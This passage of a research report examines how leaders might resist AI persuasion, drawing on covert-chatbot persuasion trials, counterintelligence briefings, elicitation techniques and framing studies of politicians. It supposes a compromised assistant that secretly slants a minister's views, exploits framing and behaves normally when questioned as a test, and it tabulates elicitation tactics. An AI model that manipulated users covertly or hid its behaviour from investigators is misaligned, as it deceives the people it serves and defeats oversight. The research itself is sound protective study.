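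Neither group changed its opinion, but only the students who thought they had resisted strong arguments became more certain. They averaged 6.16, compared with 5.10 in a control group that read no such message. In another experiment, this extra certainty helped students resist a second message, which presented new arguments about 15 minutes later. Those who believed they had resisted strong arguments hardly changed their opinions, while those who believed they had resisted weak ones changed theirs as much as the control group did.

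Tormala and Petty's explanation is that people notice they have held out against a good argument and infer that they must be right. People can infer little from resisting a weak argument, since it might have failed against a mistaken opinion too.

The same reasoning can work against the person who resists. In another experiment, a computer program supposedly graded students' counterarguments. Students told that theirs were weak kept their opinion but became less certain of it. Their opinions also no longer predicted how many phone calls they would make on behalf of the examination (a correlation of 0.16, compared with 0.42 among students who received good grades). Someone who tries to resist and fails may be worse off still. Rucker and Petty found that people who argued against an extremely compelling message but were persuaded anyway were surer of their new opinion than people who had considered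 the message with an open mind.

Arguing with an AI assistant could leave a minister more or less sure of their position. Holding out against a system with a reputation for brilliance could make the minister surer. But the assistant answers every objection within seconds, which may make the minister feel that their arguments are weak and so become less sure. A trainer who tells the minister to argue back should therefore also make sure the minister has good arguments to use.

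*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, a two-wave experiment with 1,968 people, suggests that people more often lose confidence in their views than gain it. GPT-4 tried to strengthen or weaken participants' existing views on subjects such as housing and immigration. It reduced their confidence in those views for up to 21 days, but the experiment found no evidence that it could increase it. Some of the lost confidence may have been unwarranted. The experiment also didn't test whether a second attempt would have worked better on people who had become less sure. Greater certainty isn't always a defense either. *A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty* (2008) argues that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already has, rather than always strengthening the attitude.

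### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

The longest test of covert AI persuasion in ordinary use found very little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot with web search and the other usual features, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it before the experiment began, and their trust in it rose slightly.

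The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It could do this only where the subject fitted naturally, at most once per conversation and in a sentence or two. The other two groups used an ordinary version. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

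| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a payment of $1,500 a month (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of the chatbot's remarks on basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |
| Increase in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

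The covert effect was barely statistically significant, and the 1-point shift in support was not significant. Weekly surveys did not clearly show the growth over time that one would expect if the assistant had been wearing people down.

But the assistant rarely had a chance to try, mentioning basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, only 60 percent ever encountered the subject. On average, the assistant argued its assigned side in 1.2 conversations per person. Most people therefore read well under 100 words of argument in eight weeks, so the flat weekly results are weak evidence of what dozens of attempts would do.

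Lack of exposure only partly explains why the covert effect was smaller. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who saw at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. If a passing argument worked as well as the overt conversation, the covert effect should have been about half of 0.36, or 0.18. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068, even among people who saw the argument. Limited opportunity to argue probably explains part of this gap too. An assistant helping with a household budget can slip in a sentence about basic income, but it can't spend ten minutes making the case.

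A finance minister preparing a budget may ask an assistant about welfare payments several times a day and want long answers with plenty of evidence, so the assistant doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring up policy. A smaller test on the same platform, run before the main experiment, came closer to this situation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had secret instructions either to stress the benefits for mental health or to give a balanced account. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the main covert effect. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later, and it was no longer detectable by the end of the study, nine weeks after the slanting had stopped.

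More openings may not lead to more persuasion, however. Velez and colleagues used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the assistant would find an opening. The third of participants with the most predicted openings received 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but the first group's attitudes moved no further. Both averages are too small to show what would happen after 50 persuasive conversations.

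The covert group found the chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did, and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that this would deter a company from arguing more often or more forcefully, since that would drive customers away. But a minister whose ministry has bought one assistant for everybody can't switch so easily, and in the experiment, the covert group's trust in the chatbot and the number of messages they sent it didn't fall measurably.

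### When conversations are not independent

The 1 percent in the opening calculation is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure for an official. The calculation also treats persuasion as all or nothing, although people usually change their minds gradually. The bigger problem is that it assumes conversations are independent, which could make the 92 percent result too high or too low.

It is too high if some views are simply beyond the assistant's reach. Suppose that the chance per conversation is 2 percent for half of a minister's commitments and zero for the other half. The average is still 1 percent, but the chance of success on a randomly chosen commitment is

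½ × (1 − 0.98²⁵⁰) ≈ 50 percent.

In that case, a minister who has held out for 200 conversations probably has one of the immovable commitments, and the next 50 attempts are unlikely to change it. The total would also be lower if the minister resists well and grows more certain, or if the effects of earlier successful attempts fade. The average shift that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly disappeared five to ten months later, so a minister whom the assistant persuades in March may have returned to their earlier view before a decision in December.

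Other factors raise the total. An assistant with access to earlier conversations can drop the arguments that failed. If a conversation lowers the minister's confidence for 21 days, about 15 more working days will pass before it recovers. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found in *Tailored to you* that people rated a chatbot as more competent and useful with each session, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves. The researchers could not establish whether closeness caused the disclosure, but a persuader can use the information either way.

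Data that could show which influences dominate are only beginning to appear. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) presents 3,080 conversations in which 770 Italian adults each discussed one subject, such as climate change, with the same model once a week for four weeks. After each session, participants reported how much their opinion had changed. Researchers can use these reports to check whether later sessions moved people more than earlier ones, but there is no untreated comparison group because every participant talked with a model about their subject.

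Training that fades would barely change the yearly total. If it halves the 1 percent chance for the first 50 conversations and then stops working, the total falls only from 92 to 90 percent. Reducing the number of attempts lowers the total much more. A minister who discusses a particular decision with the assistant ten times instead of 250 faces a total chance of about 10 percent, even without training.

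## What do counterintelligence briefings do for officials who are targeted?

Security services have long had to protect particular officials from patient, well-informed persuaders. In defensive briefings, they tell officials how a foreign intelligence service is likely to approach them and whom to contact if it does. Officials may also have to report certain contacts and trips, which investigators follow up. The services don't appear to have published data on whether briefed officials are harder to recruit or influence than unbriefed ones. The reporting rules and the investigators may well protect officials more than the briefings do.

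### From first contact to pitch

*An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013) discusses how the CIA trained its officers to recruit agents, and a blog post by MacDonald summarizes the steps. The officer first spots people who might have useful information, then assesses their access, motives and vulnerabilities. Next, the officer develops a relationship and finds out how the person might respond to small requests. Only then does the officer make the pitch, which is the offer to work for the service.

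According to a US Defense Security Service leaflet, the officer is by that point fairly confident of the answer, and the target probably knows that something about the relationship is dubious. A briefing therefore has to cover the earlier steps, when the contact still looks like an ordinary acquaintance.

Burkett wanted recruiters to rely less on the traditional list of motives (money, ideology, compromise and ego) and more on Robert Cialdini's principles of influence, such as reciprocity, authority and liking. Cialdini also worked on the training that featured the fake stockbroker, so recruiters and resistance trainers have been using some of the same psychology.

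Some recruiters want to change an official's opinion. Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of MI5, warns politicians about cultivation, which means building a long, deep relationship with someone to gather information, recruit or manipulate. Its examples include attempts "to influence deceptively towards a particular position" (quoted in House of Lords Library, 2026). Even a politician who resists may be useful, because the recruiter can mention the acquaintance to seem credible to others.

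In June 2026, the security services of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States described how Chinese military intelligence recruits people online. The UK Defence Journal (2026) sets out the stages. A fake consultancy advertises for a policy or defense analyst and ranks applicants by their likely access to sensitive information. It then commissions a trial report on a subject such as international trade. For later reports, the recruiter offers more money for more privileged information, saying the client needs it. New Zealand's security service (NZSIS) adds in its *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* that by the time candidates realize who they are dealing with, they have often already shared something they otherwise wouldn't have. The recruiter asks for only a little more each time, so candidates have no obvious moment to stop.

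AI could remove the main limit on this method, which is the recruiter's time. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a report by an American think tank, predicts that one AI system could develop hundreds of these relationships at once and refer to each target's grievances in its pitch. Semafor's *Intelligence alliance warns of China's spy recruiting efforts* links the June alert to concern that China is already using AI to flood recruitment sites with deceptive offers. Beijing called the accusations fabricated.

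### Drawing people out

Recruiters learn a good deal through elicitation before they ask for anything improper. *FBI web page and brochure on elicitation techniques (copied from FBI.gov)* (cyberwar.nl, 2015), a Dutch blog's copy of the FBI's material, describes about 20 techniques. The table shows how a recruiter might use five of them on an official preparing a tariff.

| Technique | How it works | What the recruiter might say |
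|---|---|---|
| Bracketing | Offer a high and a low figure so that the official narrows the range | "I suppose it will end up between 5 and 25 percent." |
| Deliberate false statement | Say something wrong so that the official corrects it | "Your ministry has given up on steel, of course." |
| Feigned incredulity | Express doubt so that the official defends the plan | "Nobody could get that through by June." |
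| Trading confidences | Reveal something so that the official feels obliged to do the same | "I shouldn't tell you this, but our side is divided." |
| Macro to micro | Move from a general subject to a specific one, then back again | A question about world trade, then one about the minister's deadline |

These techniques rely on habits that are useful in most conversations, such as being polite, trying to seem well informed and correcting mistakes. People also underestimate the value of what they know. *Elicitation* (2021), a leaflet from the US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, points out that unclassified details collected over a long period can together reveal what an adversary wants to know.

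The FBI lists "a desire to convert someone to our opinion" among the tendencies that recruiters exploit. This complicates a remedy suggested by Tomaino's experiments, having people try to persuade the AI so that they argue back more. A minister who does this with a compromised assistant may resist better in that conversation, but will also tell it which reasons matter most to them.

The advice for deflecting elicitation is to change the subject, point to a public website, give a vague answer or ask "Why do you ask?" An official can do any of these without accusing anybody, and so loses very little if the acquaintance is innocent.

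Recognizing when such a response is needed may be harder. Hanns Scharff, who questioned captured Allied airmen for the German air force in the Second World War, was friendly and asked few direct questions. He gave prisoners the impression that he already knew almost everything. He made claims for them to confirm or correct, and showed no particular interest when they told him something new.

Oleszkiewicz, Granhag and Cancino Montecinos (2014), in *The Scharff-technique*, tested this interviewing technique on 60 people who played informants with knowledge of a planned terrorist attack. The researchers told them to reveal neither too much nor too little. Those interviewed with Scharff's technique revealed more new information than those asked ordinary open and direct questions. They also underestimated how much new information they had revealed, whereas the other group overestimated it.

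If officials make the same mistake, they could honestly report that a chat was harmless after giving away something important. But the participants were playing a role and had instructions to reveal something, so the experiment doesn't show how much a guarded official would say. It also tested a questioning technique without testing how to resist it. *Managing disclosure outcomes in intelligence interviews* notes that most research in this field has focused on interviewers. Trials that test whether awareness training makes people reveal less are hard to find.

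### General warnings and named suspects

Some briefings describe methods without naming a suspect. The FBI's *Counterintelligence Threat to Academic and Scientific Travelers* (2011) tells researchers that foreign services will try to collect information from them abroad, and lists nine forms of elicitation. The NPSA's 2025 guidance for politicians and their staff also focuses on behavior, whichever country is responsible. According to Al-Monitor's *UK's MI5 warns politicians they are targets of Russia and Chinese spying* (2025), the guidance advises them to "keep track of odd social interactions", such as frequent requests to meet privately, and to be careful about "overt flattery".

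Other warnings name a specific person. In January 2022, MI5 issued an alert alleging that a lawyer, Christine Lee, was involved in political interference for the Chinese Communist Party and had facilitated donations from foreign nationals to British politicians. The speaker of the House of Commons circulated the alert to lawmakers. Lee sued MI5 to clear her name and lost.

A warning that names a recruiter is much easier to use, since a politician only has to recognize the name. But the security service must already have identified the recruiter, and a mistake could ruin an innocent person's reputation. A general warning avoids both problems but leaves the politician to decide which of many friendly people might be dangerous.

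### Duties to report

Reporting rules take some of that decision away from the individual. According to the DCSA leaflet, American companies whose employees hold security clearances must report all contacts with known or suspected foreign intelligence officers, and any contact suggesting that a foreign service may be targeting an employee. The Defense Security Service's list of reportable contacts also includes gifts, favors and special treatment meant to put employees under an obligation. An employee can report an expensive dinner even if they believe it had no effect on them.

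Rules on foreign travel and contacts can also be stricter for a junior analyst than for the people whose decisions matter most. Security Executive Agent Directive 3, in force since 2017, requires most American clearance holders to get approval before private foreign trips and to report close, continuing contacts with foreign citizens, but it exempts the president and the vice president. The UK government's *MI5 issues guidance on countering espionage and interference* encourages politicians to report suspicious interactions, "however apparently minor", but does not require them to.

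People also lose much of this support when they leave government and no longer have a security officer at work. In 2025, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned that foreign spies were posing as headhunters, consultants and think tanks to approach current and former federal employees, as Defense One (2025) reported during the Trump administration's mass layoffs. The center's bulletin, *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* (2025), tells people who think they are targets to contact the nearest FBI office.

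### A briefing withheld and a briefing with two purposes

Counterintelligence officials may decide not to brief a target, because a warning that protects innocent people can also help guilty ones hide evidence. In July 2016, the FBI opened an investigation, Crossfire Hurricane, into possible links between Donald Trump's presidential campaign and Russia. Bill Priestap, the FBI's head of counterintelligence, decided against giving the campaign a defensive briefing. According to The Washington Times (2019), he told the Justice Department's inspector general that a briefing would have alerted the campaign to the investigation, and that people in the campaign might themselves have solicited Russian help.

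On August 17, Trump attended an FBI briefing with Chris Christie and Michael Flynn. The Washington Times (2020) reports that all three thought its only purpose was to protect them. But the FBI had made Flynn a subject of its investigation the day before, and the agent who gave the briefing also wanted to observe him. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) concludes that using briefings this way could damage the trust they depend on, and recommends requiring senior officials' approval for any such use.

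Distrust can also make an ordinary briefing useless. A document from Senator Ron Johnson's office cites a July 2020 request by Democratic leaders in Congress for the FBI to give all members a defensive briefing. That August, the FBI warned Johnson, a Republican, that he was a target of Russian disinformation. Johnson later said the briefers had offered no specific evidence and that he suspected a political motive. A security service often can't reveal its evidence without exposing a source, so officials have to take much of a briefing on trust, and those who distrust the briefer may dismiss an accurate warning.

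### Counting reports

Britain's "Think Before You Link", which the FBI has adapted for Americans, is the best-known public campaign on online recruitment. NPSA's *Think before you link*, a briefing pack for managers, teaches four steps: recognize a suspicious profile, realize the potential threat, report the profile to a security manager and remove it from your network. The UK government's *New app to counter malicious approaches online* announced an app to help users identify fake profiles and reported that hostile actors had targeted more than 10,000 British people in a year.

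The published results mostly show how many people the campaign reached. Government Security Profession's *Think before you link to the civil service and beyond* (2021) reports more than 85,000 views of a short LinkedIn advertisement. The NPSA pack recommends that organizations also examine reporting statistics and run surveys or focus groups afterward. Reporting statistics are more useful than views, but they are hard to interpret. Suppose that a ministry's staff receive 50 hostile approaches and 1,000 genuine ones in a year, both before and after a campaign:

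| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile approaches reported | 10 | 20 |
| Genuine approaches reported | 10 | 100 |
| Total reports | 20 | 120 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Reports have risen sixfold, though staff have become worse at telling hostile approaches from genuine ones. The campaign may still have been worthwhile, because the security office now learns of 20 hostile approaches instead of 10. If it can check 120 reports, the extra suspicion does little harm beyond taking up some investigators' time. But a minister who has to judge alone whether to believe a briefing has no office to sort out the false alarms.

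Prosecutions are even weaker evidence of whether briefings work. Nextgov's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026) counts at least five cases in 2025 in which the US Justice Department charged current or former government personnel with passing sensitive information to foreign services. Nobody outside the services knows how many other people the recruiters approached, or how many refused because of a briefing. Some of the accused may also have understood what they were doing, in which case recognizing the approach wouldn't have stopped them.

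A security service could run a better test by randomly assigning staff to receive a briefing now or six months later, sending both groups a mix of simulated recruitment attempts and legitimate approaches, and comparing what they disclose and report.

### When the suspect is an assistant

The usual warning signs don't fit an AI assistant very well. Most of its conversations with a minister are already private, so it doesn't need to ask for a private meeting. It doesn't have to offer money or coax out information, because the minister shares drafts and plans with it to get useful help. Flattery might still be a warning sign, but many ordinary chatbots flatter their users.

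Rules on reporting and limiting contact need more adjustment for AI assistants. An official can report each meeting with a foreign diplomat, but reporting every exchange with an assistant would produce hundreds of reports a month and make the few that matter hard to find. Cutting off a suspicious acquaintance is also much easier than switching off a system that a whole ministry uses to read its mail.

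The outside investigator has the closest equivalent when the persuader is an AI assistant, and in some ways the investigator's job is easier. After a dinner with a recruiter, an investigator can't repeat the conversation and has only the official's memory of it, which the Scharff experiment suggests may be unreliable. With an assistant, the investigator can read the full conversation if the ministry has kept a log. The investigator can also ask the assistant the same question again from a different account, or ask a model from another supplier, and look for differences that favor one policy.

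This requires access that a supplier may not want to give, and an investigator who doesn't rely on the same assistant to analyze the logs. An altered model might also behave normally when a question looks like a test. Investigators also face a new form of Priestap's dilemma. If they warn a minister that the assistant may be compromised, and the minister mentions the warning in a chat or an email the assistant can read, whoever controls the assistant may find out.

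Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, reports that MI5's director general, Ken McCallum, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre in October 2026 and warned that AI was "supercharging" cybersecurity threats. But most public guidance for officials still concerns people who hide their identity, and an AI assistant can mislead a minister without hiding what it is.

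## Are leaders and experts harder to persuade than the people in the experiments?

Leaders and experts probably respond to information much as other people do, though they may defend their political views more stubbornly. The evidence is indirect, because nearly every trial of inoculation, prebunking or AI warnings used students, voters, employees or online volunteers. It comes from other kinds of experiments that political scientists have run on politicians and officials, some of which gave ordinary citizens the same task.

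### The same experiment on elites and the public

In 2022, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer reanalyzed 26 studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on political elites and on ordinary people. The elites included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. The effect differed significantly between the two groups in 39 of 162 comparisons. Some differences would arise by chance in so many tests, and after Kertzer corrected for this, 19 remained, which means the groups did not differ significantly in 88 percent of the comparisons.

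Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, checked this count. They removed 23 effects that they considered unsuitable, such as placebos and non-political treatments, and combined similar results from the same study. The share of comparisons with a significant difference rose from 12 to 23 percent, so most still showed none.

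Their more serious concern was that most of the treatments hadn't clearly affected anyone. Of the 139 remaining effects, only 28 were significant among the public and 30 among elites. If a treatment affects neither group, the two will look alike, even if a stronger treatment would affect them differently. The groups differed in 43 percent of the cases where the treatment had a significant effect on the public, and in 63 percent of those where it had one on elites.

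Those higher percentages probably exaggerate the gap, because choosing only the results that were significant in one group favors cases where chance made that group's response look large. Many of the elite samples were also small, so the experiments could easily have missed real differences. Because Guntermann and Lenz report the size of each gap but not its direction, their averages don't show whether elites were harder or easier to influence. Kertzer's count is a good reason not to assume that leaders differ from everyone else, but it doesn't show that they are the same.

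### Identical facts in different words

The clearest evidence that politicians are open to influence comes from choices in which only the wording changes. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave several decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and to citizens of those countries. One task was a well-known problem about a disease outbreak. In the standard version, 600 people are at risk, and participants choose between a program with a certain result and a gamble with the same expected result. Some participants read that the certain program will save 200 people, and others read that 400 people will die under the same program.

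Another task was about a government loan program for small businesses. The program had failed to earn back its original $500 million, and the department running it wanted $100 million more. The table gives the results from the study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

| Choice | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Took the gamble when the options described gains | 41% | 36% |
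| Took the gamble when the options described losses | 80% | 71% |
| Voted to extend the loan program | 84% | 71% |

Changing the wording moved politicians by 39 percentage points and citizens by 35. The facts are the same in both versions, so the shift can't be a warranted change of mind. *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives* (Sheffer and Loewen, 2018) also found framing effects among 440 local politicians in the United States.

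An AI assistant could exploit this without making a false claim. If a minister is choosing between two plans for a failing shipyard with 600 workers, the assistant can write that the cautious plan saves 200 jobs or that it loses 400. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second would probably make a riskier plan more attractive.

Sheffer and colleagues interpret the loan result as a stronger tendency among politicians to keep investing in something because of what they have already spent on it. But politicians may instead have been readier than citizens to accept an official forecast. The department predicted that the extension would recover both the new money and the earlier shortfall, so anyone who believed the prediction had a good reason to vote yes. The size of the earlier loss also made no significant difference to politicians' votes. If politicians do accept forecasts more readily,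 that would be worrying when the forecasts come from an AI system.

The politicians were also more likely than citizens to stick with whichever policy the researchers presented as the status quo. An AI assistant that drafts a list of options usually decides which one to describe as the current policy.

### Evidence that a politician doesn't like

Framing sways politicians too easily, but they can also be too hard to persuade. Researchers surveyed 954 Danish city councilors and randomly assigned each councilor one of two similar tasks. The first gave invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools. The councilors had to calculate the percentages themselves, which were 84 percent satisfied for one school and 75 percent for the other. The second task was about satisfaction with road maintenance.

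When the two suppliers had neutral names, about three-quarters of the councilors correctly picked the better one, and their politics made no difference. When one supplier was public and the other private, between 84 and 98 percent of the councilors whose views on privatization best fitted the correct answer got it right, compared with only 38 to 61 percent of those whose views conflicted with it most. Danish citizens showed a similar pattern and did not differ significantly from the councilors.

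The researchers then tested whether more evidence would help by showing each councilor one, three or five sets of figures on rehabilitation after injuries, all pointing the same way. When the private provider was better, the gap between those who welcomed the answer and those who didn't grew from 28 points with one set to 50 points with five. This was mostly because people who welcomed the answer became better at finding it, while the others hardly improved. When the public provider was better, the gap grew by a similar amount, but the increase wasn't statistically significant.

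This resistance might protect a politician from an AI system that persuades mainly by supplying many claims, but it would also block good advice, since the figures the councilors resisted were correct. It gives no protection when the assistant argues for something the politician already wants to believe. The councilors were also only reading a table, whereas an assistant in conversation could ask why the politician doubts the figures and respond to the answer.

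In a related experiment, 889 Danish councilors and 2,109 members of the public compared providers of care for the elderly. The experiment tested the effect of telling participants that they would have to justify their judgment, a remedy that had worked on ordinary people in earlier research. This requirement made members of the public rely less on their political views but made politicians rely on them more.

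In a separate test, both groups put more effort into studying information when they expected to justify their conclusions, so laziness doesn't explain the politicians' behavior. They may have used that effort to prepare a defense of their existing position, since voters and opponents punish them for inconsistency. Sheffer and colleagues also found no benefit from accountability. Politicians were about as likely to extend the loan program whether or not they imagined reporters questioning them a month before an election.

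The justification result is the best reason not to assume that training that works on the public will also work on leaders. Asking people to justify their decisions improved judgment among the public and worsened it among politicians, although both groups had initially shown much the same bias. Asking a minister to defend every decision in front of colleagues, as a safeguard against a slanted assistant, could make the minister cling to their first view.

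### Confident officials who still learn

Professional policymakers don't seem to be better calibrated. In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to study policymakers, practitioners and researchers. Before seeing any evidence, the policymakers expected better results from development programs than the other two groups did. They were also more certain, though they said they knew the programs less well.

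When participants then saw the results of real evaluations, they changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad. They also paid relatively little attention to confidence intervals, which show how uncertain an estimate is. Suppose an assistant reports that a training program raised employment by 8 points, with a confidence interval of −2 to 18. A reader who remembers only the 8 will believe something much stronger than the study found, even though the assistant included the interval.

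Officials are open to evidence, however. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluation studies and changed their beliefs when they learned them. They sensibly valued larger studies more, but made no distinction between studies from rich and poor countries. They therefore overlooked whether a result from elsewhere would apply to their own town, which could matter as much as a study's size.

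This is in slight tension with *Training Policy Makers in Econometrics*, which describes an emerging consensus that policymakers are very reluctant to change their beliefs. But it also cites the Brazilian work as evidence that they do respond to research. Both claims could be true if officials learn readily about practical matters on which they have no public position, but resist on subjects that divide the parties, like the one used in the Danish experiments. If so, leaders would be easiest for an AI system to influence on technical questions that nobody is campaigning about.

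In Vivalt, Coville and Kc's *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, policymakers chose between hypothetical programs to raise school enrollment. They would accept an estimated effect 5.0 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the program. A trusted human expert's recommendation can therefore outweigh a fair amount of evidence, presumably including evidence that an AI system has selected.

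### What office adds and takes away

Knowledge should make a leader harder to persuade, and there is some direct evidence that it does. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was modestly smaller among people who knew more about the issue. But this finding concerns AI's lead rather than its total effect, and well-informed people might resist both kinds of persuader better, or neither. The knowledgeable participants were also members of the public who volunteered for an online survey, and few can have known a subject as well as a minister who has run a department for years.

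People who initially disagreed with the AI's position were not protected from persuasion. The AI's lead was 8.7 points among people who initially agreed relatively little with the position and 3.7 points among those who agreed more. This may be partly because people who already agree have less room to move. Disagreement also doesn't imply commitment. A politician who has defended a policy on television has stronger reasons to stick to their view than a survey participant who has just rated a policy 30 out of 100.

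The larger difficulty is that no leader is an expert on everything they have to decide. Politicians have reportedly used chatbots on subjects from Medicare to public opinion in Venezuela, which suggests that leaders often consult them about things they don't know. Prime Minister Kristersson's habit of asking for a second opinion is safer in this respect, because he presumably already has an opinion to compare it with. A former finance minister may know a lot about taxes but little about vaccines, and an assistant that answers their questions on both will soon be able to identify the weaker subject.

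Staff can make up for a leader's ignorance, and few participants in persuasion experiments had anyone to consult. But this protection depends on the staff having an independent source. Suppose an AI assistant tells a minister that a dam is safe, and the minister asks an engineer in the department, who asks the same assistant. The engineer's answer looks like confirmation, and because policymakers give expert recommendations so much weight, it could make the claim more persuasive than it was coming from the assistant alone.

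Politicians also have practice at being lobbied. They know that a steel company's representative wants a tariff, so they can weigh the argument with that in mind. This experience might help when an AI assistant's owner has an obvious interest, but it is less useful when they can't see whose interests the assistant serves. Doctors who had met drug representatives for years still tended to believe that promotion affected only their colleagues.

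Several features of the job may make leaders easier to persuade. A warning works best when people have time to think, and a minister may have only ten minutes between meetings. Leaders are used to flattery, so an assistant that praises their judgment may not seem suspicious. The policymakers in Vivalt and Coville's study were more certain about programs they knew less well, and someone who is confident despite knowing little is unlikely to ask for a claim to be checked.

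Power could also make people less willing to take advice, since they get used to being right or at least to being obeyed. A leader who discounts advice might ignore a slanted assistant, but might equally ignore the security official who warns that it is slanted. Much may depend on whether the leader thinks of the assistant as an adviser or as a tool for working out their own thoughts. If they think of it as a tool, its suggestions may feel like their own ideas, and the leader may be less skeptical of them.

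### What carries over from the public

It is fairly safe to assume that leaders share the public's sensitivity to wording and its tendency to misread unwelcome evidence, because researchers have found both in elected politicians. AI persuasion probably works on leaders too, at least on subjects where they have no fixed view, but the size of the effect is unknown. The effect of resistance training on leaders is even less certain, because requiring people to justify their judgments had opposite effects on the public and on politicians.

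Even the politicians in these experiments were somewhat removed from the decisions at issue here. Most Danish councilors are part-time politicians, and Brazilian mayors don't control missiles. None of the experiments described above included AI company executives, who may know more about how these systems persuade but also rely on them more heavily.

Testing the leaders themselves would run into simple arithmetic. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual level of significance, an experiment with two equal groups needs about

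n = 15.7 / d²

people in each. For a training effect of d = 0.3, that is about 175 per group, or 350 politicians. Sheffer and colleagues managed 382 in their loan experiment. Finding out whether training works only half as well on politicians as on the public, at d = 0.15 instead of 0.3, would take about 700 per group, even if researchers already knew the effect on the public exactly. The Danish survey invited all 2,445 of the country's city councilors and got answers from 954.

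The world has roughly 200 heads of government. Even an experiment that included all of them could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.4 or more, which is larger than most training effects that researchers have found in the public after a few weeks. Evidence about leaders will therefore have to come from similar people, such as legislators, senior civil servants and former ministers. A trial with several hundred of these people, using a real AI assistant and topics from their own work, would be more informative than another survey of online volunteers.

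## Does hardening leaders also block warranted changes of mind?

Hardening a leader against persuasion can block good arguments, because the same methods strengthen true and false beliefs. A minister who wrongly believes a dam is safe, and who has practiced answering three objections, will find it easier to dismiss an engineer's report about cracks. Politicians may be especially prone to this, since many of the Danish councilors already misread correct figures they didn't like. The harm from this training depends on how often the leader's advisers are right.

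### A warning that protected mistaken beliefs

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which the AI argued for the better-supported side. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person exchanged three rounds of messages with a version of ChatGPT instructed to persuade them of the consensus view among academic economists without making up evidence.

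Before the conversation, a control group saw only a waiting screen. A second group read an even-handed warning that AI systems may be biased despite their makers' efforts. A third group read that the model's training data leaned toward the party they opposed, so Republicans read about a liberal slant and Democrats about a conservative one. A fourth group read the same text, plus facts suggesting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, favored the opposing party, and saw a photograph of him with either Donald Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi.

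In the control group, agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points among people who read about the slanted training data and by 0.86 among those who also read about Altman, 28 percent less than in the control group (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40). The share of people who fully abandoned their misconception was 34.4 percent in the control group and 22.1 percent with the strongest warning, so that warning prevented more than a third of these reversals. The even-handed warning made no significant difference.

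People who read the strongest warning wrote more, argued more and showed little sign of simply dismissing what the model wrote. Inoculation is meant to encourage this kind of counterarguing, but here it helped people keep beliefs that most economists reject. Those who read the warning also became less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again (d = −0.20) and less supportive of politicians using AI to gather information on policy (d = −0.24).

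The warnings about Altman were factually true but one-sided. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund, and Republicans read that he had donated to Joe Biden's campaign. Each group saw the part of his record most likely to make them distrust the same model. A minister's rivals could discredit an accurate AI adviser in the same way.

Some people who didn't change their minds may have been reasonable, since economists can be wrong and a short chat may not be a good enough reason to abandon a long-held view. But the warnings contained no information about rent control or taxes.

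A blanket warning against AI persuasion could lose a large benefit. According to *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026), chatbots instructed to correct people's financial misconceptions shifted beliefs by about 49 points relative to a comparison group, and worked best on the most deeply held misconceptions. Chatbots without such instructions didn't push back, and talking to them could even entrench a mistake. A ministry that forbade its assistant to argue with ministers would lose some useful corrections.

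### Doubting accurate news

Warnings about misinformation can have a similar side effect. In *Can Fighting Misinformation Have a Negative Spillover Effect?*, Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme (2023) had 1,305 Americans read an article and then rate the credibility of four accurate news headlines. People who had read that misinformation was everywhere gave lower ratings than people who had read about a painting's restoration. Reading a false article also lowered the ratings, but not when a fact-check followed it. A message that misinformation is fairly rare led to higher ratings than the warning did, though no higher than the article about the painting.

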